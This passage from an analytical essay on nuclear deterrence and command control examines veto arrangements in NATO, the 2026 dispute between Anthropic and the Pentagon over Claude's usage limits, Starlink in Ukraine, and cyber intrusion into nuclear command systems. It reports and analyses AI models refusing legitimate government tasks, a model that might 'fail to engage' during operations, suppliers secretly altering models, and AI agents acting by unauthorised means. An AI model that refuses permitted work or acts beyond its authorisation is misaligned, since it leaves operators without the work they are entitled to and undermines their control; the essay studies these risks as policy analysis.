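The American veto was a problem from the start. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, European governments feared that Washington would be less willing to use nuclear weapons once Soviet missiles could easily reach American cities. A fleet that needed Washington's approval could not relieve this fear. If Moscow put the chance of American approval at 0.30, it would put the chance of the fleet firing no higher, even if it was certain that every other ally would agree.

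In a February 1963 meeting recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, President Kennedy wondered whether the proposed multilateral nuclear force could attract anyone unless the United States gave up its veto, which he saw no reason to do. He also did not see why Europeans should trust each other more than they trusted the Americans. Walt Rostow, then a State Department official, replied that the Germans cared less about control than about "first-class citizenship" and keeping the United States tied to them. If Rostow was right, the force might have reassured West Germany without making the Soviet Union more afraid of retaliation.

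Removing the veto would have alarmed the Soviet Union. According to Alberque, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, did not object to NATO's existing nuclear arrangements, but he feared that West Germany would try to replace the new force's unanimity rule with majority voting and so eliminate the American veto. Washington took such fears seriously. The Wilson Center's *Meeting Minutes, Council of Ministers of the Netherlands, 'Multilateral Nuclear Force'* (1964) show that the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, asked the Dutch foreign minister to tell the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the force was not intended to give Germany control over nuclear weapons. The veto therefore held down Soviet estimates of r, even though it also kept the fleet from raising p.

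American and British officials discussed whether the veto over a shared force should be a physical lock as well as a legal right, and how they would recover the force if NATO collapsed, according to a record at the National Security Archive. A legal right would have been enough among loyal allies, but a lock would also have protected against an ally that tried to seize the weapons.

In January 1965 Britain offered an alternative to the Multilateral Force, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which would have combined British and American submarines, British bombers and some ships with mixed crews. President Johnson considered it unworkable. NATO instead settled for more consultation and created its Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. Many historians date the end of the Multilateral Force to late 1964, but *Killing the MLF?* argues that the proposal troubled the alliance well into 1966 and that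 Britain deserves some credit for ending it.

### Separate centres of decision

Britain and France also have their own nuclear forces, which they can use without American permission. In its Ottawa Declaration, NATO (1974) recognised that these forces were "capable of playing a deterrent role of their own" and strengthened the alliance's overall deterrent. PISM, a Polish research institute, dates the idea that these forces complicate an adversary's calculations to 1974, but the declaration does not mention calculations or separate centres of decision. NATO includes both ideas in its current policy, where it says an adversary must contend with decisions made in Washington, London and Paris as well as by the alliance.

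The arithmetic above supports this argument for independent control, but the argument was also convenient for Britain. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, says British officials constructed the rationale during the Cold War, when it was hard to define a role for their weapons that American forces could not fill better.

Russian writing gives the doctrine only weak support. RAND's *Evolving Russian perceptions of the British and French nuclear deterrents* reviewed publications by Russian military experts from 2010 to 2024. The experts rarely discussed the British and French forces as part of NATO's deterrent. They considered the British force able to do unacceptable damage, but weaker than the French one because it relied on the United States. They regarded the French force as highly credible and independent, but not as a direct threat to Russia.

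Suppose Moscow puts the chance of American retaliation for an attack on an ally at 0.30. If it expects Britain always to follow Washington, the British force adds nothing to p, the overall chance of retaliation. If it gives France a separate 0.05 chance of retaliating, p rises only to 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.335. Three nuclear powers would deter an attack little better than one. The experts' articles may not reflect what Russian leaders believe, and the review ends before the latest changes in French and British policy.

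In July 2025 the UK and French governments' *Northwood Declaration* (2025) described their forces as "independent, but can be coordinated". IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025) calls this the first signal that the two countries are willing to align their nuclear postures in new ways. Coordination could raise or lower p. In the example with two allies, a correlation of 0.5 lowers p from 0.51 to 0.405. If coordination also raised each government's chance of acting from 0.30 to 0.40, p would rise to 0.52. Early reactions suggest that Moscow is paying attention. Wolford, Black and van Hooft (2025), in *Can More British and French Nuclear Cooperation Help Deter Russia?*, quote a Russian deputy foreign minister saying that Russia would take account of the two arsenals' "aggregate potential".

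France has since involved more allies in its nuclear deterrence while refusing to share the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, a speech at France's nuclear submarine base, Macron (2026) announced a policy of "forward deterrence". Allies can join exercises and may host French nuclear-capable aircraft. Spreading the aircraft across Europe would complicate an adversary's calculations. But allies will have no part in planning or ordering nuclear use, or in defining the vital interests that would justify it. Macron also refused to give a strict guarantee, arguing that it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty.

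By July, a nuclear-capable French Rafale jet had spent time at a German air base (Höller, 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*). A host government might be able to obstruct flights from its own bases, much as Britain might have kept American cruise missile crews from reaching their firing areas. But unlike a partner in a dual-key arrangement, it could not stop France from using the same weapons from French territory.

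### What an adversary can exploit

An adversary facing a veto rule has to frighten only one government. Suppose two allies each have a 0.30 chance of acting, and the adversary threatens one of them until its chance falls to 0.10. Under a veto rule, p drops by two-thirds, from 0.09 to 0.03. Under independent control, it drops from 0.51 to 0.37.

American officials used a version of this argument against formal consultation. In 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told NATO's secretary general that detailed procedures might tempt the Soviets to test the alliance's cohesion. According to an American position paper from the same year, if NATO's council held a veto, an enemy might hope to paralyse the alliance by destroying a single channel of consultation. Washington had an obvious interest in keeping control, but its worry had some basis. In the mid-1950s some in the Danish government had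 not wanted any role in nuclear decisions, because they expected strong public pressure to oppose nuclear use if voters learned that Denmark had a say.

Consultation can also alarm an adversary. In 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told some of its stations abroad to look for preparations for a NATO nuclear attack, and described NATO's nuclear consultations as part of those preparations. Michaels finds that the KGB knew the procedures fairly well but badly misjudged how NATO would use its weapons. Talks that allies regarded as a restraint could have looked to Moscow like preparation for an attack, and so raised its estimate of r.

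Independent control creates other difficulties, because each ally bears the consequences of decisions it did not make. In 1974 France deployed the short-range Pluton missile, which it would probably have fired at targets in West Germany as Soviet forces approached the French border. The West German government asked for a promise of consultation for more than a decade. President Mitterrand gave one in February 1986, but when the Cold War ended the two countries had still not settled how consultation would work. An adversary might also retaliate against the whole alliance for a strike that only one member wanted.

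Bargaining becomes harder too, since a promise by the United States does not bind France. A deal with one government can also unsettle its allies. In 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to consult each other urgently if nuclear war threatened. West Germany's defence minister, Georg Leber, said many German officials took this to mean that the nuclear powers would have to consult before using nuclear weapons, which would seem to undermine NATO's strategy. American officials had to insist that their obligations to allies had not changed.

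ENSG's *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (2026), a report on European security, warns that ambiguity and mixed signals could make nuclear coercion more attractive to Russia, whereas NATO treats an adversary's uncertainty about separate decision centres as an advantage. More centres help if each has a real chance of acting, but they may not if each government leaves it to another to act. If having a nuclear ally lowered each government's chance of acting from 0.30 to 0.15, the probability p that at least one of two governments acts independently would be about 0.28, slightly less than for one government alone.

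### Relying on an ally's technology

A government can have full legal authority over a weapon and still need another country to maintain or supply it. Britain decides for itself whether to fire its nuclear missiles, but the missiles are American Tridents. A Russian academic wrote in 2021 that this dependence "firmly binds Britain to American strategic interests". Wolford and colleagues, who quote him, think Russian analysts confuse industrial dependence with a lack of autonomy. That mistake can still make the British threat less credible.

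France has tried to avoid such doubts. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française* bases the country's freedom of decision on French warheads and missiles, and on communications under national control. But France also plans to share warning data. The ministry's *Time for Strategic Clarity* describes a project with Germany to combine satellites and ground radars and alert the decision centres of all partner nations. Each government would still decide for itself, but one false alert could mislead them all. In the two-ally example, perfectly correlated mistakes would raise r under a veto rule from 0.0004 to 0.02, which removes the rule's main benefit.

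An ally that relied on another state's AI models, cloud services or data could face the same two problems. The supplier might be able to cut off the service, giving it a veto the ally never agreed to, and allies that used the same model might make the same mistakes. The first problem may be worse than it is with Trident, because a missile already aboard a British submarine keeps working when London and Washington quarrel, whereas an AI model running on American servers could stop. An ally that ran its own copy of the model would be less exposed, though it would still depend on the supplier for updates. Russian opinions about Trident can't show how much an adversary would discount an ally's threat because of this dependence, especially if the AI did only routine work and the ally could fight without it.

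## Frontier AI controlled by both companies and governments

Armed forces that buy frontier AI depend on a supplier, usually a company in their own country. The company has no recognised right to decide when its government uses force. But it trains the model, and it can refuse to sell unless the customer accepts limits on the model's use. Whether such a limit works as a veto depends on which part of the system it applies to.

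### What each party controls

| Part of the system | Who controls it | What a restriction there can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company | Make the model refuse a task or do it badly |
| New versions | The company builds them and the military decides whether to install them | Add or remove a refusal when one version replaces another |
| Usage terms | Both, by agreement | Make a use a breach of contract, even if the model will do it |
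| Hosting | Whoever runs the computers: the military, a cloud provider or the company | Cut off access |
| Operational orders | The military | Decide who uses the model and for what |

Suppose a contract forbids using a model to choose targets without human approval, and an officer tells the model to do so anyway. If the limit exists only in the contract, the model complies. The company can complain, sue or decline to renew if it finds out. A technical limit stops the model from doing the task. The company may have trained the model to refuse, in which case it refuses without anyone at the company knowing. Or the company may run the model on its own computers, notice the request and block the officer's account. Only a company that runs the model itself can intervene during an operation.

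The best-documented example is Claude, a family of models made by the American company Anthropic. Its dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, produced two court rulings in 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the military received its version, Claude Gov. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and afterwards cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. A monitoring tool scores requests for risk, but it cannot block them and Anthropic cannot read the scores. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The usage terms for military customers were set only by contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them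 after delivery.

In 2025, however, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that Claude would not answer some of its questions, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The episode shows that training can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has more safeguards than Claude Gov, so the episode is weak evidence about the military version.

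Even rare refusals could matter in long tasks. If a model wrongly refused one step in 200, independently each time, a 100-step plan would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one refusal. A human planner could work around most of these, but an autonomous system might stop.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of lethal autonomous warfare: Claude would identify a target, determine that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launch the strike. The Pentagon did not then regard these terms as dangerous, and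 it had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for frontier models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Under this standard the law is the only limit, and the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what it allows. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put equivalent wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

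Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Lin, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake might be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make part of the objection to surveillance more serious.

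When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential.

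Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

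The formal decisions followed on 3 March, under two separate laws, and Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of these laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation challenged there. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private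 company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| End of the list of harmful acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
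| Hostile motive required | Yes | No |
| Government retaliated for speech | Yes | No |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. She found no evidence that the company was a saboteur, and noted the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin traced that distrust to the company's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She also said the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company.

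Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that they held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the motive. They accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, so the rulings are compatible on that point. They also let Hegseth choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude.

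Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers only subversive or deceptive acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Because she thought the law did not authorise the designation, she did not need to decide whether it had violated the First Amendment.

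The courts disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and Amodei had published a long essay on the subject in January, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only when the talks failed. Lin relied instead on the facts that the restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, the private talks were polite, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. But that statement both criticised the Pentagon and rejected its terms, so the timing alone cannot show which of the two provoked the punishment. Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" supports Lin's reading, while his ultimatum over a contract term supports the majority's.

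On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's complaint that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then. The designation under the second law stayed in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic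 FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advised defence contractors to keep treating it as binding.

### Whether commanders could rely on Claude

The Pentagon's original case was weak. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do this to a delivered model. The government offered no evidence in reply and had abandoned the claim by May. According to Anthropic, quoted in Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, the government's new theory was that the company might secretly build limits into a future model before delivery and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them.

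This later argument is stronger, and it does not require Anthropic to be malicious. The company openly trains Claude to follow its chosen principles. If Anthropic believes a use is wrong or unsafe, its next model may be reluctant to do that task and similar ones. A commander might not discover this until the model failed. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the Pentagon feared a refusal during an operation could cost lives.

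The Pentagon also had reason to think the limits might grow. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. Lin regarded this as an offer to relax the rules, but having to call a supplier for permission would look much like a veto to a commander under fire.

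The distrust grew further when an Anthropic executive commented to a software contractor about the use of Claude during a military operation, and the Pentagon took the comment as a challenge. Katsas described a dispute over whether the contract barred that use, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin found that the record did not show whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic took no known action to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that the company had no objection to it.

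Anthropic's best argument is that its limits described what the product could safely do, just as an aircraft manufacturer can state a plane's maximum safe altitude without taking command of the air force. The company knew how its models failed, disclosed the limits in advance, left testing to the Pentagon and offered to help it switch suppliers. If the models really were too unreliable, removing the restriction would have given commanders a weapon they could not depend on either. An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target can also raise an adversary's estimate of r.

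The comparison with an aircraft fits the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance, which rested partly on a political judgement about what the law should forbid. The comparison is also specific to the models of early 2026, and Amodei referred to "today's technology". If a later model proved reliable, a company that kept the limit on weapons would have to defend it on other grounds, and the Pentagon would have a better case that the company was setting policy.

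Even critics of the designation accept part of the Pentagon's argument. A Lawfare analysis found serious legal problems with the government's actions but agreed that there were some concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier. Excluding Anthropic addresses only some of these concerns, because it removes a contractual limit and a company the Pentagon distrusts, but any replacement will also be a model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. At the May hearing Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That unpredictability is a reason for caution about using any frontier model in a weapon, even if its maker has agreed to all lawful uses.

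### What an adversary might infer

Both cases were about procurement law, free speech and fair procedure. Neither court considered how Russia or China would interpret the dispute, so any effect on deterrence can only be inferred. It would depend first on how much an American threat relies on one model.

Take the earlier example in which p is 0.30, r is 0.02, L is 100 and B is 10. Suppose the adversary sees a 20 per cent chance that the American response needs one particular model, with no substitute ready, and a 10 per cent chance that the model would then refuse or be unavailable. The combined chance of failure is 2 per cent, which lowers p from 0.30 to 0.294, and the threat still deters easily. It would fail only if p dropped to 0.12, which would require the adversary to see a 60 per cent chance that the model would cause the response to fail. Nobody has shown that any American threat depends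 that heavily on a commercial model. For a nuclear threat the dependence is probably close to zero, although AI may shape the information that leaders receive.

Substitute suppliers reduce the dependence further. Google, OpenAI and xAI already supplied models to GenAI.mil, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If each of two suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of failing at a critical moment, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. Their failures may not be fully independent. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so an adversary might suspect that scruples about military work are common among the people who build these models. But the employees were acting in a personal capacity, and their employers had not promised to follow them.

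Switching also takes time. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which suggests that its staff and contractors had built the model into many systems. An adversary planning an attack within weeks might see an opportunity in a disrupted transition. But the Pentagon chose to begin the transition during a war, so it probably did not think losing Claude would cripple its operations.

Anthropic's public limit on autonomous weapons could in principle have lowered r by reassuring an adversary who feared that an American machine would attack by mistake. But the limit covered only one supplier's models. Suppose autonomous weapons account for half of an r of 0.02, and Claude would have run a quarter of them. The limit would then lower r by only 0.0025. The adversary also could not check whether the military was obeying the contractual limit, which Anthropic itself could not monitor. A government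 policy covering all suppliers would reassure the adversary more, if outsiders could verify it. The limit on surveilling Americans has no obvious bearing on a foreign adversary's fear of attack.

The demand for all lawful uses may have had a small effect in the other direction. A rival could take it as a sign that Washington intends to build fully autonomous weapons. It could equally be a refusal to let any contractor write military policy, the principle Hegseth stated. Since the wording fits both intentions, a cautious rival may prepare for the more threatening one.

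Punishing Anthropic might have signalled resolve, since a less determined government might not have given up a leading model to keep its freedom of action. But much of the loss fell on Anthropic, which told Lin's court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government also weakened the signal by continuing to negotiate. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. A foreign analyst could interpret this record as firm insistence on military control or as departments pursuing conflicting aims. In any case, confusion over procurement is poor evidence of how a president would respond to an attack.

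An adversary might pay more attention to the government's power to compel companies. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences, so a rival would be unwise to count on a company's objections lasting long in a major war. Yet forcing a company to deliver a model is easier than forcing its engineers to train a good one. The D.C. Circuit ruling confirmed only that the government can exclude a supplier, which ends the supplier's influence but also gives up its product. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors feared similar treatment. Some may accept the Pentagon's terms while others avoid defence work, which could strengthen or weaken American capabilities.

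The US government can also cut off a model for its own reasons. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company disabled both for all its customers to comply. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, points out that close allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The US government created more uncertainty for those allies than Anthropic's principles did.

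### Starlink in Ukraine

Elon Musk's company SpaceX had the real-time control that Anthropic lacked. It runs the satellite internet network Starlink and can decide where the service works. Ukrainian forces came to depend on Starlink for communications and drones soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

That September, Ukraine wanted coverage near Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's biography originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn the service off. Isaacson then corrected this, explaining that coverage had not been active there and that Musk had declined to extend it. The difference matters legally and politically, but the drones had no connection in either account.

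Isaacson also reported that Musk had spoken to the Russian ambassador, who warned him that an attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response. If so, Russia had found a way to deter a Ukrainian operation without changing anyone's mind in Kyiv. It needed to frighten only one party, as with a veto shared between allies. A company may be easier to frighten than a government because it has no territory to defend and its owner can withdraw from the war. But it may also see a real danger that the government has discounted, and its refusal could then prevent a disaster.

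In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave it a legal claim to the service, but SpaceX still operated the network. With Claude Gov, Anthropic had less power than SpaceX to interfere with an operation in progress, but the Pentagon had more trouble knowing what it had received. A satellite link either works or doesn't, while a model can work for months before it gets a request that it handles badly. To avoid both problems, a military needs to host its own copy of the model, test it thoroughly and keep an alternative ready.

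### China's relations with its AI companies

Chinese companies are much less able to refuse their government in public. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a policy called military-civil fusion encourages civilian firms to share technology with the armed forces. Companies also know that open criticism may be punished. In 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial technology firm Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The dispute did not involve weapons, but an AI executive would probably keep it in mind when considering whether to publish a statement like Amodei's.

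An American planner would therefore have little reason to expect a Chinese company to block a military operation. If the planner put the chance of such a veto at 1 per cent in China and 5 per cent in the United States, p would be slightly higher for an otherwise identical Chinese threat. This inference rests on laws and a few public cases. Chinese firms may delay, bargain or quietly avoid military work, and foreigners would seldom hear about it, so the lack of public refusals is poor evidence that firms never refuse in private.

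Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model's numerical values so that anyone can download and run the model. An army with its own copy can keep using it without the developer's permission. Any other army can do the same, so this advantage comes more from how the developer distributes the model than from China's political system.

A government can control a company without controlling everything the company's model does. Chinese rules introduced in 2023 require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so companies train their models to refuse some political requests. A military customer can ask for a version without those refusals, and Beijing can order the company to remove them, but the customer, like the Pentagon, would still have difficulty finding out whether the training has left other effects on the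 model's behaviour.

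## Contested control of a state's own systems

When control is contested, the interference has no recognised authority behind it and is often secret. The Pentagon, by contrast, could read Anthropic's limits before rejecting them. An ally that refuses to turn its key to a missile under split control is exercising an agreed right, but a hacker who blocks the same missile is not. The hacker will usually hide the interference, so the owner may not discover it until an order fails.

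| Source of interference | Example |
|---|---|
| Outside intrusion | A rival's hackers cut the link between a leader and the missiles |
| Compromised supplier | Somebody secretly alters a component or an AI model before delivery |
| Insider or faction | An officer launches without an order, or a group of officials agrees to block one |
| Unintended behaviour | An AI agent pursues its task by means that nobody authorised |

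Schlesinger's informal check on Nixon's launch orders in 1974 was interference by an insider.

Interference can weaken deterrence by lowering p or raising r, but p and r are the adversary's estimates, so the effect also depends on who knows about the interference. Jon Lindsay's essay for the Nautilus Institute makes roughly the stronger argument that contested control always weakens deterrence because interference can change p or r in these ways.

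### A disabled arsenal that only the attacker knows about

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains that a state can reveal its nuclear weapons and still threaten to use them, whereas revealing an intrusion into an enemy's systems shows the victim what to repair. Moscow could parade its missiles through Red Square because Washington could not stop them all, however much it knew about them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of discovering it. A state therefore struggles to make a credible threat to use an intrusion, because the details that would prove it isn't bluffing would also let the victim block the attack. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

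A made-up example shows how this could lead to war. Two nuclear states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. One of them, the attacker, has secretly disabled most of the other's arsenal. If there is a war and the owner's weapons still fire, the attacker loses 1,000. If they don't, it takes the territory at a cost of 20, for a net gain of 80. Either way, the war costs the owner 1,000. If x is the chance that the weapons fire, war is worth

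80(1 − x) − 1,000x = 80 − 1,080x

to the attacker, which therefore prefers war to getting nothing if x is below about 7.4 per cent. The crisis then unfolds like this:

1. The attacker puts x at 0.02. War is worth 58.4 to it, so it demands a share of the territory worth 60.
2. The owner puts x at 0.90 and assumes that the attacker does too. On that figure war would be worth −892 to the attacker, so the demand looks like a bluff.
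3. Agreeing would cost the owner 60. Refusing risks a loss of 1,000, but the owner should still refuse if it puts the chance of war below 6 per cent.
4. The attacker could explain why it is so confident. But the owner would then look for the intrusion and repair it, and the attacker would lose its advantage.
5. The attacker keeps quiet, the owner refuses, and they go to war.

Both sides would have been better off with the deal at 60. The owner is wrong about one fact, and the attacker cannot correct it without hurting its own position, though neither side has reasoned badly.

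The outcome is different if the weakness is common knowledge. If both sides put x at 0.50, the owner's threat is less credible than before, but deterrence still holds because war is worth −460 to the attacker. If both put x at 0.02, deterrence fails, but the owner knows this and can give up 60 to avoid losing 1,000. A state whose control is openly in doubt can lose territory, but it is less likely to end up in a war it expected its weapons to prevent.

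Allies can also have false confidence. A country may provoke a rival because it does not know that its protector's nuclear weapons no longer work.

The weak point in this argument is how sure the attacker has to be. If its loss from retaliation would be 10,000 rather than 1,000, it would need to estimate x at below 0.8 per cent, and few hackers could promise that. Lindsay's later essay emphasises the practical obstacles, which include long reconnaissance, rehearsal and predicting how the victim's staff would work around a failure. He still considers the hidden intrusion the most dangerous of 21 routes from hacking to nuclear escalation, because even clear-thinking leaders could follow it. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the danger to be greatest when a strong state confronts a much weaker one, as when the United States confronts North Korea. This is plausible, since the stronger state has fewer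 weapons to disable and can try to destroy or intercept the rest.

There is some evidence that governments have wanted to be able to interfere with an enemy's control of its forces. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about a secret American programme called Canopy Wing, which reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to use computers to imitate commanders' voices. The public details are sketchy, and the documents do not show that the methods would have worked.

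### If the owner detects an intrusion

Gartzke and Lindsay predict the outcome of a crisis based on whether an intrusion is real and what the system's owner knows about it.

| | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Owner detects nothing | Stable deterrence | War |
| Owner detects an intrusion but cannot repair it | The rival can bluff, or the owner may rush to launch | The rival can coerce the owner, or the owner may rush to launch |
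| Owner detects an intrusion and believes it has repaired it | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

The middle row has two possible outcomes because an owner that learns its weapons may fail has good reason to compromise, but may instead panic and fire them while it still can. Lindsay regards firing them as less than fully rational, since it invites retaliation that the owner is now badly placed to deter. Any compromise may be short-lived, because the owner can go back on it once the weapons work again.

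Successfully repairing a compromised network restores the balance of power but not trust, because spies and saboteurs get into a network in much the same way. The owner therefore cannot easily tell whether the rival was preparing an attack or just checking that the deterrent worked.

### War games with vulnerable command systems

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people behave when they have such an advantage or know that a rival has it. Their war game had 580 players, about 71 per cent of them American, in 115 teams. The players ranged from students to senior officials and officers, and 16 per cent reported nuclear expertise.

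Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly assigned each team an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. An exploit was a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system (NC3), and a vulnerability meant that the neighbour could do the same to the team. The briefings described the two in almost the same words, as an attack that would probably succeed and would prevent nuclear launches for an unknown length of time.

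| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with an exploit did. Many players seem to have trusted their own exploit more than they feared the neighbour's, even though the two were described in matching terms. About 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces in that scenario, 39 included hacking.

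Vulnerability mostly made players more cautious. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it had restrained their nuclear use. Some had concluded that their weapons might not work. This is evidence against the common fear that a state with vulnerable command systems will rush to strike first.

Some vulnerable teams responded by giving up control, either delegating launch authority to lower commanders or planning to automate retaliation. One team told its commanders to answer a successful attack on NC3 with nuclear weapons, and intended to announce this to the neighbour. The threat might deter a hacker, but an intrusion meant to prevent a nuclear launch could then cause one.

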